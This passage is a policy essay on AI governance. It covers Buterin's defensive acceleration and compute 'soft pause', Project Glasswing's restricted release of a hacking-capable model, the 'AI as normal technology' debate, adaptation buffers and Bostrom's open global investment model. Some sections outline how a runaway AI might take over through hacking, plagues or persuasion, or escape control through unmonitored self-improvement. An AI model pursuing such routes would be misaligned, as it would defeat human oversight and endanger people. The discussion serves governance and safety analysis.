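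The button would also take years to become effective, because older hardware would lack the chip. Suppose the world's AI compute doubles every year, all new hardware has the chip and the old hardware keeps running. The old hardware would supply a tenth of all compute after about 3.3 years and a hundredth after about 6.6 years. A 99 per cent cut in compute would therefore become possible too late for someone who expects superintelligence in five years, unless owners retired or refitted their old machines.

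Buterin suggests random inspections to catch cheating. But a state that makes its own chips could leave out the trusted component, and it would have to agree to admit inspectors. Treaties that cap compute face the same difficulty with inspections. Buterin still prefers his scheme to American export controls and to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's strategy, in which the United States gains a decisive advantage and then forces limits on China. If limits are necessary, Buterin wants them to bind everyone equally.

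He calls both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps". He expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now, so the time gained helps only if people use it to build defences.

### How much of a head start defenders need

The value of extra time depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning whether a technology makes attacking or protecting cheaper and easier. Suppose, for example, that attackers need 5 days to turn a software flaw into a working attack, while defenders need 30 days to write a fix and install it on every machine. If both sides learn of the flaw on the same day, the last machines are exposed for 25 days. To avoid that, defenders must learn of it at least 25 days before attackers do.

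The head start defenders need is the time they take minus the time attackers take. The table shows how it changes if AI speeds up one side or both. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Case | Days to attack | Days to fix everywhere | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 30 | 25 days |
| Attackers speed up | 1 | 30 | 29 days |
| Defenders speed up | 5 | 10 | 5 days |
| Both become ten times faster | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 days |

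The period of danger would shrink if AI helped attackers and defenders equally, but it may not. An AI system might write both an attack and its fix within hours, while a hospital might still need weeks to test the fix on equipment it cannot switch off.

Publishing a fix can also end the head start, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Suppose the developer learns of the flaw first and publishes a fix on day 5. Attackers who start from the fix have a working attack on day 10, so an organisation that installs the fix on day 30 has been exposed for 20 days. Faster installation would have helped that organisation, but an earlier warning to the developer would not have.

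### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders a head start of this kind in April 2026. Its general-purpose model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. It had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* by CSIS, an American think tank. On 7 April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use the model to secure their own software, instead of releasing the model to everyone. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes this as a "differential access program" limited to a few major technology companies.

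The most useful assessment is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026), which reviews the public evidence. It distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of the flaw. It combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit-building, and finds Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

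The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so part of the increase may reflect higher spending on the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. In curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

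*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports an improvement, with the largest gains in multi-step simulated attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

For d/acc this is moderately encouraging. Defenders found many flaws while access was restricted. The model's skill at attacking also helped them, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves people from investigating false alarms. Such a model is therefore hard to classify as offensive or defensive technology. However, the figures count the flaws that organisations recorded, not the machines they fixed. Epoch AI concludes that if capabilities like these became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to prevent a big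 increase in successful attacks.

The head start was also shorter than the technical lead might suggest. If other developers had stayed on the earlier trend, they would have matched the model's exploit-building in about November 2026. But on 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic itself launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Nine weeks is well over the 25 days in the example above, but it leaves much less margin for a company that has to fix hundreds of flaws at once, or for its slowest customers.

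Anthropic, a private company, decided who counted as a defender. Choosing large technology companies makes some sense, because a fix to a popular browser protects every user who installs it. But a hospital or foreign ministry with its own specialised software gains little unless it also has access, and a government on poor terms with Washington would be unlikely to get it. Outsiders also had to take much of the evidence on trust. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that people were hearing about a powerful model they could not evaluate.

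Of Buterin's four words, "defensive" and "differential" describe Glasswing, but "decentralised" and "democratic" do not. Releasing the model's weights openly would have been more decentralised, but attackers would have received the model on the same day as defenders. Giving defenders a head start requires excluding other people, and somebody has to decide whom to exclude. A public body that used published criteria and heard appeals would be more accountable than a company, but it would still be a central authority.

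### Verdon's case for general acceleration

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who promotes e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, thinks Buterin is too cautious. The two debated in a16z crypto's podcast episode *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), which first aired on 25 March. Andreessen's investment firm, a16z, re-aired it to a wider audience in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

According to BitcoinEthereumNews' *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?*, a second-hand account of the exchange, Verdon's main argument is that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than any regulation or technical design can concentrate it. On this view, slowing down to build safeguards would let less scrupulous developers pull ahead.

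Buterin's essays contain a reply to the first claim. Many markets are natural monopolies, and recursive self-improvement could let the strongest AI pull ahead of the others very quickly. Even in Ethereum, where people valued decentralisation, one program once ran more than 70 per cent of the network. Its share later fell below 45 per cent, which Buterin attributes to deliberate, coordinated effort rather than the market.

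Verdon's warning about rivals is a stronger objection to the soft pause than to the rest of d/acc. A country can improve its air filters or computer security without slowing its AI research, and these defences are useful even if nobody else builds any.

Verdon and his allies also object that decentralised governance is slow and easy to capture. Votes held on a blockchain can take weeks to attract enough participants, while AI development continues. Voting power usually depends on how many tokens a person holds, so an AI company could buy influence over the system meant to check it. Buterin has seen something similar in Ethereum, where wealthy holders dominated an early voting tool. These problems are a good reason not to put such votes in charge of AI, but they matter less to most of d/acc, which consists of technologies like vaccines and secure browsers that don't depend on voting.

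The concentration of chips and data centres is a more serious problem. BitcoinEthereumNews points out that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC dominate their production, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft run huge clusters of them. Encryption and blockchains do not provide anyone else with this hardware. Supporters of d/acc could answer that people don't need to own a frontier model to defend themselves against one. That is partly true of cyberattacks and engineered diseases, but such defences give people no say in how the owners of frontier models use their economic or military power.

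Buterin's emergency measure, a soft pause, also depends on this concentration, because it is practical only while most AI computing runs on industrial hardware and a few manufacturers can build in the trusted chip. Projects such as Bittensor, which coordinates AI training across many people's computers, aim to reduce the dominance of the large providers. If they moved frontier training onto consumer machines, they would spread power as Buterin wants, but his pause would no longer cover that training.

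### Where attack stays cheaper

Buterin accepts that defence cannot win everywhere, noting that nobody wants a world where people have to wear body armour. Biology may be one of the hardest cases. He wrote in 2023 that a person could design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and receive the genetic material within five days. Under his ideal system, detecting a pandemic and giving people around the world access to a vaccine would take up to a month. Causing a pandemic takes far more than obtaining genetic material, but the attacker chooses the pathogen and when to release it, while vaccine makers start only after someone notices the outbreak.

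Air filters avoid this disadvantage because they are already running when the attack comes and do not have to recognise the pathogen. Defence looks most promising where it is general and installed in advance, which is also the aim of broader resilience policies. It looks weakest where defenders must first identify a new threat. It is hard to imagine any defence against some of the black balls in Bostrom's urn, such as his easily made nuclear bomb.

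Buterin's examples of past success have the same limitation. He argues that newer technology often fixes problems that older technology caused, provided people make the effort, and cites smog and the ozone layer. Those problems grew slowly enough for people to see the damage and respond. An engineered plague might not allow that much time, and a superintelligence that escaped control might allow none.

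### Whether defence works against a superintelligence

In 2025 Buterin asked how an AI would take over the world. It might hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other. He matches these methods with cyber, biological and information defence. He also thinks cutting compute by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide whether humans win a fast conflict with a runaway AI.

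Buterin's list covers attacks, but people might also lose control by handing it to AI. If AI made better decisions than managers and ministers, organisations that relied on it would do better than others, and humans could become irrelevant without anyone hacking or deceiving them. None of the four kinds of defence addresses this. Buterin describes the same pressure when he argues that, under competition, civilisations in which humans play a lesser role would outperform those that insist on human control.

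He also doubts that ordinary defences would hold forever. He wrote in 2023 that unless a world government stopped every small group with a few processors, someone would eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, and no group of humans with hand-held tools could match it. He does not trust a balance of power among many superintelligent AIs either, because one might pull ahead and even a stable balance could leave humans as pets.

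Buterin's long-term answer is for humans to become part of the superintelligence. Developers would begin with tools that keep a person involved at each step, as when an artist and an AI take turns improving a picture. Brain–computer interfaces would later make the exchange much faster, and people might eventually upload their minds to computers. He acknowledges worries that such steps are irreversible and could give powerful people further advantages, so he would like an open-source movement to take a leading role. The plan assumes that a human and an AI together can keep up with an AI alone. If the human part slows the system down, competition would favour leaving the human out.

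Buterin would rather see everyone wait than let one group develop advanced AI first. In nine small polls he ran on social media in 2023, most respondents chose a ten-year delay for all over a ten-year monopoly for any company, government or international body. People who answer his polls are probably more suspicious of central power than the general public, so the results are weak evidence of what voters would accept.

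Buterin has kept to this position. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reported that he had written an essay against "Plan C". Under that plan, which the blogger Scott Alexander has discussed, a supposedly safe company would seek a decisive lead. Buterin called instead for open access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight. But if open access extended to the strongest hacking models, defenders would lose the kind of head start that Glasswing gave them.

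## Spreading AI widely and making society resilient

Buterin wants better defences because he fears that AI may advance very fast. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, recommend some of the same policies because they expect AI to change society slowly. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly, but over decades. If AI follows that pattern, people have time to adapt, and governments can make society more resilient without deciding who may have AI.

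### The argument from slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of new methods, such as language models, from their application in products and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Adoption takes time because it requires new habits, new ways of organising work and sometimes new laws. A sudden advance in a laboratory would therefore not cause an equally sudden change in the economy. They think this holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because benefits and risks come mainly from using AI, not from developing it.

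Electricity is one of their main precedents. It had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners didn't gain much until they rearranged whole buildings around production lines.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor surveyed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, for instance to assess criminal risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe how a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

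Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary regulation to handle races between companies, as it did in meatpacking, mining and aviation, where firms cut corners until regulators held them responsible for the harm. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead of Cruise after Cruise lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor also see little reason for countries to race to the bottom, since a country that adopts unsafe AI mostly suffers the accidents itself. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, and fear of military disadvantage is one of the main reasons states find it hard to stop racing.

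### What they recommend and what they reject

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there is a dilemma. Defending against a superintelligence would mean concentrating power over AI, whereas defending against people who misuse ordinary AI means spreading it. They doubt that a compromise would work, so they start with policies that help in either case:

- **Social foundations:** protecting the free press and fair labour markets.
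- **Knowledge and skill:** research on risks, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and transparency requirements for developers.
- **Preparation for particular dangers:** early-warning systems, incident reporting, legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and help for defenders who want to use AI.

They also favour competition, open-weight releases and polycentric governance, in which many overlapping bodies make rules and none has final authority over everything. They concede that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

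They reject "nonproliferation", meaning attempts to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Their examples include requiring licences to build or distribute powerful models, banning open weights, controlling exports, removing dangerous knowledge from models, and limiting outsiders' ability to adapt them.

Part of their objection is that AI would spread despite such limits, because the methods are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3.

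Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation creates the concentrated power that a third attractor is supposed to avoid. If only a few companies may build the best models, they face less competition, and only their own researchers have the access needed for much safety work. A flaw in one model could affect every product built on it, much as computer worms once spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows.

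The journalist Derek Thompson challenged Kapoor and Narayanan on this in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026). He accepted their view of the economy but thought AI's unpredictable dangers could justify stopping companies from selling some products. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan say that measures need special justification if they act before anyone has demonstrated harm, burden people who did not cause it, or bypass normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the case for it must be. By this standard, they consider export controls on chips "a modest intervention", and they think testing models before release could give defenders useful time. This position is milder than the original essay suggests.

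They still fear that restrictions will spread from models to published research and the movement of researchers. The history they cite only partly supports this fear. The American government tried to limit encryption software in the 1990s, but courts and later administrations undid those limits, so such restrictions do not always become permanent.

Resilience is also hard to achieve, because it needs legislators, agencies, hospitals and power companies to act. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the federal government is bad at this sort of work. Dividing the work among so many bodies prevents any one of them from abusing the programme, but it also means that no single body is to blame if the programme never happens.

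### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues explain how adaptation could work by dividing the path to harm into steps. A developer creates a capability, and it spreads. Somebody then uses it dangerously, which causes an initial harm and, later, wider damage. Restrictions on AI act on development and spread. Adaptation takes both as given and acts on the remaining steps:

- **Avoidance** makes the dangerous use more difficult or less attractive.
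- **Defence** makes an attempt less likely to succeed.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after an attempt has succeeded.

A company could counter fraudulent emails tailored to individual employees, for example, by making staff contact details harder to find (avoidance) and training people to recognise the emails (defence). It could also keep false documents on its servers, so that a thief who got in could not tell which secrets were real (remedy).

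In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner observes that the cost of the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Society's deadline to prepare is the end of what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available.

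Toner thinks trying to withhold a fixed capability forever would become steadily more invasive. She imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough, and inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land. But she supports delaying the spread of a capability, which lengthens the buffer. Forecasting the capability earlier also lengthens it, because people can start preparing sooner.

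Tests in January might show that a frontier model could guide a beginner through attacking a town's water supply by shutting down the pumps. If an open-weight model can do the same in October, the town has a buffer of nine months. The measures below apply the suggestions of Bernardi and colleagues to this case, with hypothetical times.

| Measure | Type | Months needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements to prosecute attackers abroad | Avoidance | 36 |
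| Better detection of intruders | Avoidance | 5 |
| A network for sharing warnings between utilities | Defence | 3 |
| New pump controllers | Defence | 30 |
| Spare pumps and a rehearsed repair plan | Remedy | 8 |

If work on all five begins in January, the detection system, the warning network and the repair plan are ready in time. If developers also hold back comparable open models for six months and better forecasting gives three months' more notice, the buffer doubles to 18 months, but the new controllers still arrive a year late. When the buffer is short, remedies should therefore get a larger share of the money than they would in a plan with more time, even though relying on them means accepting that some attacks will succeed.

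Toner accepts that this may not be enough. If several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic upheaval and a possible loss of control over AI, she writes that she would not "particularly like our chances". She also limits her argument to human misuse, because people have long experience with the misuse of new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

### Open weights as a check on concentration

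Open-weight models help to end the buffer, but they are also one of the main ways Narayanan and Kapoor hope to keep power over AI spread out. A company that raises its prices or cuts off a customer has to compete with free alternatives, and outside researchers can study open models closely. Bernardi and colleagues say the benefits include more widely shared decision-making power, less market concentration and external scrutiny.

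They also warn that small teams can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, and that people have already used open models to make sexual images of real people without consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* emphasises terrorism. When a model runs on someone's own hardware, no company can notice that the person is asking about chemical or biological weapons, or check what happens to the answers. Private weights can also leak. Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after the company gave researchers access.

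How strong a check open models provide depends on how far they trail the frontier. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap at a few months at most. In December the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were still some months behind the leading American ones. This lag is a problem for both sides of the debate. It gives a water company little time to prepare, because an attacker needs only a model good enough to get past its defences. But if the owner of the newest model gains a decisive military or commercial advantage, rivals with a model some months older may be too late to stop it.

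Open models also seem not to have prevented concentration so far. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, observes that two or three laboratories are consolidating into an oligopoly with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. Hardware is concentrated too. Ali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two-thirds of the cloud computing market. Ali proposes the rules that governments have long applied to utilities: equal treatment of customers, systems that work together and, if necessary, breaking up companies that own several stages of production. American legislators, for example, regulated railway prices when railways carried 90 per cent of the country's coal. Such rules would address a cause of concentration that open weights do not, without giving attackers a new model.

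### How fast change was in 2026

Surveys of ordinary workplaces mostly support the claim that adoption is slow. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup found that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16 per cent used it daily. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. The original essay described a similar pattern in 2024, when 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

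These averages give little information about the places where speed is most dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. AI companies can skip much of it too, because they use what they invent. Among computing and publishing firms, the Census figure is above 60 per cent.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. By October, OpenAI's agents were completing about 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied greatly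 with the kind of work. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the agents failed 75 per cent of the time at writing complex code for running models, and that some researchers used $23,000 worth of agents a day. At such prices, the companies with the most money are likely to gain the most from automated research.

The rise since March is steep, but OpenAI itself expects overall progress to be slower than such figures suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks.

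The forecasters at the AI Futures Project all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. The group is known for "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) builds on an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, that is a speed-up of about 1.7 times (2 to the power 0.8), which puts Anthropic five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario.

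If the 80 per cent is right, METR's range for the total still implies a speed-up from AI of anywhere between 1.2 and 2.4 times. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before it floated on the stock market and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check the most important step. Other evidence also suggests a speed-up, however, including a faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text.

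### The authors' reply

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their framework but now attach a clearer condition to it. Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026) that the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurred, such as recursive self-improvement. Even then, he argued, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

In September Narayanan responded to an Anthropic chart of how much of the company's research AI could do. He objected that each step from delegating tasks to an intelligence explosion needs a separate argument. He cited programming as a precedent, since many teams now let AI write nearly all their code yet ship products only moderately faster and still need human engineers. He also warned that science as a whole can slow down even as each scientist becomes more productive, particularly if they all use similar models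 and arrive at similar ideas. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify well enough to hand over.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers frontier agents produced when asked to do open-ended AI research. They see a widening gap between agents' performance on such work and on tasks with easily checked answers. But those agents dated from mid-2026 at the latest, and stronger models have since appeared. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly, which should make their position easier to refute than it was in 2025, when they acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that their worldview could look "almost tautological".

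Their critics think the argument fails here. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, ending in AI that can do the things Narayanan and Kapoor consider out of reach. The main question is whether the remaining bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory. Clinical trials and factory construction would still take time after such a loop, but computer hacking, persuasion and the design of the next model might not.

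Narayanan has moved partway towards the critics. He thinks people keep control of AI research by being involved in it, and that a fully automated loop could destroy that control. He therefore calls closed-loop self-improvement a better target for regulation than compute thresholds. Regulating it would restrict how companies develop AI, whereas the 2025 essay favoured regulating how people use it.

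### Policies that survive fast change

Most of the resilience programme is still useful if the prediction of slow change is wrong. Rehearsed repairs, incident reports and whistleblower protection help however fast change comes, although measures like the new pump controllers may come too late. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but suggests their policy conclusions may be right anyway, because slowing defensive work would be most dangerous when attackers are improving quickly.

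In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and co-authors from both camps also agree on the need for transparency, independent audits and enough government expertise to track AI's progress. They would keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own and prevent unmonitored self-improvement.

The case for open releases depends much more on the premise. Suppose open models are now six months behind the frontier. If everyone's pace of progress doubles, open models will match each new frontier capability after only three months, which halves the time defenders have to prepare. If only the leading laboratories double their pace, open developers will take 18 months to match the capabilities that appear at the frontier a year from now. Defenders would then have more time, but open models would be a much weaker check on the leading laboratories.

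Delayed release is more robust. Defenders would use a model first, as in Project Glasswing, and the developer would publish the weights later. The developer could shorten or lengthen the delay as evidence came in, but whoever controlled the delay might be tempted never to end it.

Monitoring self-improvement is narrower than licensing every powerful model, because it applies to a few companies with enormous computing budgets and not to ordinary users. But a regulator would need to see how those companies conduct their research, including the kind of evidence Anthropic redacted, and would need the power to stop them.

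## Open global investment in AI companies

A regulator strong enough to stop an AI company could limit what the company builds, but its owners would still take the profits. If the company built AGI, they could become extraordinarily rich and powerful. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests letting people and governments worldwide become owners too.

In this model, one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to investors everywhere. The companies obey safety rules set by their host government, which promises not to seize them. Bostrom says the present situation roughly approximates the model. He is not strongly convinced of it, but offers it for comparison with more radical plans. He intends it for the period before full superintelligence.

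Bostrom's main argument is that property law is old and well tested, unlike a scheme invented for AGI. Open global investment also leaves current executives and investors in place, so they have less reason to fight it, and private money can pay for most of the work. He therefore thinks companies could adopt it much sooner than governments could set up a joint project like Intelsat, the international satellite consortium.

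### AGI Corp

Bostrom's fullest example is a single American company, "AGI Corp", whose shares trade on a stock market. It has these features:

- Anyone can buy shares, including foreign governments and their citizens. Even rival powers may invest, perhaps up to a limit of 20 per cent for any one country.
- Charities and other independent bodies that aim to benefit humanity ideally own a significant part of the company.
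- The board meets more often than an ordinary board and has more resources for internal oversight.
- The American government can block unsafe products, or halt work on stronger models until the company meets safety standards.
- The government pledges not to nationalise the company or tax away its profits. The company also spreads its data centres over several countries, so that no single government can seize them all.

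Bostrom describes three classes of share, all with a right to profits. A class A share has 1 vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000, though he says these numbers are only illustrations. Anyone might be able to buy class A shares, while only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the others. Founders might receive class C shares. Bostrom says that, ideally, many people would have both profits and votes.

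A small class of shares like this can carry a lot of voting power. The votes per share in this table come from Bostrom, but the share counts are invented.

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Part of profits | Part of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 million | 1 | 1,000 million | 90.8% | 33.3% |
| B | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 million | 9.1% | 33.3% |
| C | 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 million | 0.1% | 33.3% |

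The owners of class C shares have a third of the votes but receive only about a thousandth of the profits. If there were two million class C shares, they would carry half the votes. Bostrom does not specify whether the 20 per cent limit on each country applies to shares or votes. If it applied to shares, it would achieve little, because a country could buy every class C share in the table and remain far below the limit.

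### One company or many

Bostrom distinguishes a version with one leading company (OGI-1) from a version with several (OGI-N) and favours neither. OGI-N is close to the present situation.

Governments could create a single leader by giving AGI Corp subsidies and restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips. The company could also buy those competitors if the government agreed not to enforce competition law. A company with a large lead could pause while its researchers tested new safeguards and still stay ahead, but when several companies are close together, one that pauses may lose to a less careful competitor.

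Competing companies would limit each other's power and pass more of the benefits to customers. Investors who feared that one company would win everything could buy shares in all of them.

Each option brings back one of the two dangers that a third attractor is supposed to avoid. OGI-N does not by itself slow a race, and OGI-1 concentrates the technology in one officially protected company. Wide ownership makes that concentration less worrying only if the owners can influence what the company does.

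### How shares might calm a race

Bostrom hopes that foreign powers would be less desperate to build AGI first if they could own part of the company that did. The prisoner's dilemma described earlier can show how large a share they might need. In that game, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

If each side owns a fraction *s* of the other's project, a side that races alone keeps only 4(1 − *s*), and the rival that holds back receives the other 4*s*. The results of joint restraint and a joint race stay the same. Whatever the rival does, racing is the better choice when *s* is below one quarter, and restraint is better when *s* is above it. At 20 per cent, Bostrom's suggested limit, racing alone is still worth 3.2, so both sides race, but the gain from abandoning joint restraint has fallen from 1 point to 0.2.

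The calculation assumes that shareholders receive everything the winner gains, but they would not receive a military advantage. Bostrom thinks the host government might refuse to sell its strongest AI abroad, even to countries that had invested heavily. He accepts that rivals might then continue their own projects, and that shares are "certainly not enough" to make them stop at present. He thinks the prospect of profits could be the deciding factor if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous.

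### Who would own the future

Bostrom argues that an American government project would exclude 95.8 per cent of humanity, though it may seem fairer than a company that sells shares to the rich. He compares the inequality of the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything.

The Gini coefficient is 1 − 2*B*, where *B* is the area under a curve showing what share of the total is held by the 10 per cent of people with the smallest stakes, then the 20 per cent with the smallest, and so on. Bostrom assumes that all Americans, 4.2 per cent of the world's population, have equal stakes in the government project and that everyone else has none. The curve then stays at zero for the first 95.8 per cent of people and rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle 0.042 wide and 1 high, so *B* is 0.021 and the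 coefficient is 0.958, or about 0.96.

He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership. No standard database gives the figure, so he starts from the coefficient for wealth, 0.89, and raises it slightly because shares are more concentrated than wealth. By this measure, open investment is a little more equal than nationalisation. He argues that taxes on the company and its shareholders would increase this difference, because many governments would spend the money on their citizens.

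But the Gini coefficient does not show how much the largest owners hold. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of humanity, so if they had equal stakes in a nationalised project, a group of them equal in number to 1 per cent of humanity would hold about 24 per cent of it. The richest 1 per cent of people own almost half the world's wealth and probably a larger share of its stocks. Open investment would therefore include far more people than nationalisation but give the largest owners a bigger share. Someone who fears control by a few might reasonably care more about the largest owners' share.

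Bostrom has a stronger argument when he doubts that all Americans would have equal influence over a government project. Harry Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme, until he became president. A similarly secret AGI project could leave most Americans with no more say than foreigners.

Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his model, but argues that a private American company would give them even less. Governments, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares for people who cannot afford them. But many shareholders hold their shares through funds and never vote. The fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes at the large American companies in the S&P 500. Bostrom likens this to citizens delegating power to elected politicians, although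 a fund's customers do not elect its managers.

### Whether investors could trust the host

A government would be most tempted to seize AGI Corp when it was most valuable. The company might employ few people, and the public might blame it for destroying jobs, so it would have fewer political allies than an arms manufacturer.

Bostrom argues that American property law gives foreigners better protection than a treaty. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue cooperating on atomic energy after the war, but Congress ended the cooperation in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. Congress can override even a ratified treaty by passing a later law, which leaves the other country with no remedy in American courts. But the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue.

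But that protection is weakest for the investors who matter most to preventing a race. Bostrom acknowledges that emergency laws allow the government to freeze or seize foreign assets in a national security crisis. A rival power would be the most likely target. The United States and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves in 2022, and other governments will remember this when invited to invest.

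Compensation also makes up only for financial losses, as one of Bostrom's own examples illustrates. The United States guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux in 1868 and seized the land less than ten years later, after an army expedition found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money, now worth around $2 billion with interest, because they want the land. A state that had bought shares to gain a say over AGI might also consider money an inadequate substitute.

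Bostrom therefore suggests a physical safeguard as well. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the company's American data centres, which would shut down if too few messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to stop the machines. Buterin's soft pause uses similar signatures to slow AI down, while Bostrom's would protect investors. The weakness is that the host government would control the buildings and, given enough time, could replace the locked equipment, though it might still lose a valuable lead during the shutdown.

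Existing American practice is another obstacle. A government committee can block foreign investments or restrict foreign shareholders' votes and access to information. Letting a rival power buy a fifth of the country's most important company would reverse that practice when the government had unusually strong reasons to keep it.

One reader objected that the model would work badly in China, where courts protect investors less well and the ruling party interferes more in companies. Bostrom answered that a Chinese company would count as an example of his model only if foreign investors had reasonably reliable assurances, and that the objection therefore makes a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable. This is a fair reply, but he recommends the model largely because its institutions already exist, and some of them don't exist in China.

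### Anthropic's listing as a partial test

When Bostrom wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies. He noted that selling shares to the public could force such companies to reveal their plans and could weaken their founders' control. He suggested that special share classes could help founders keep control, and Anthropic used them when it listed in New York in November 2026.

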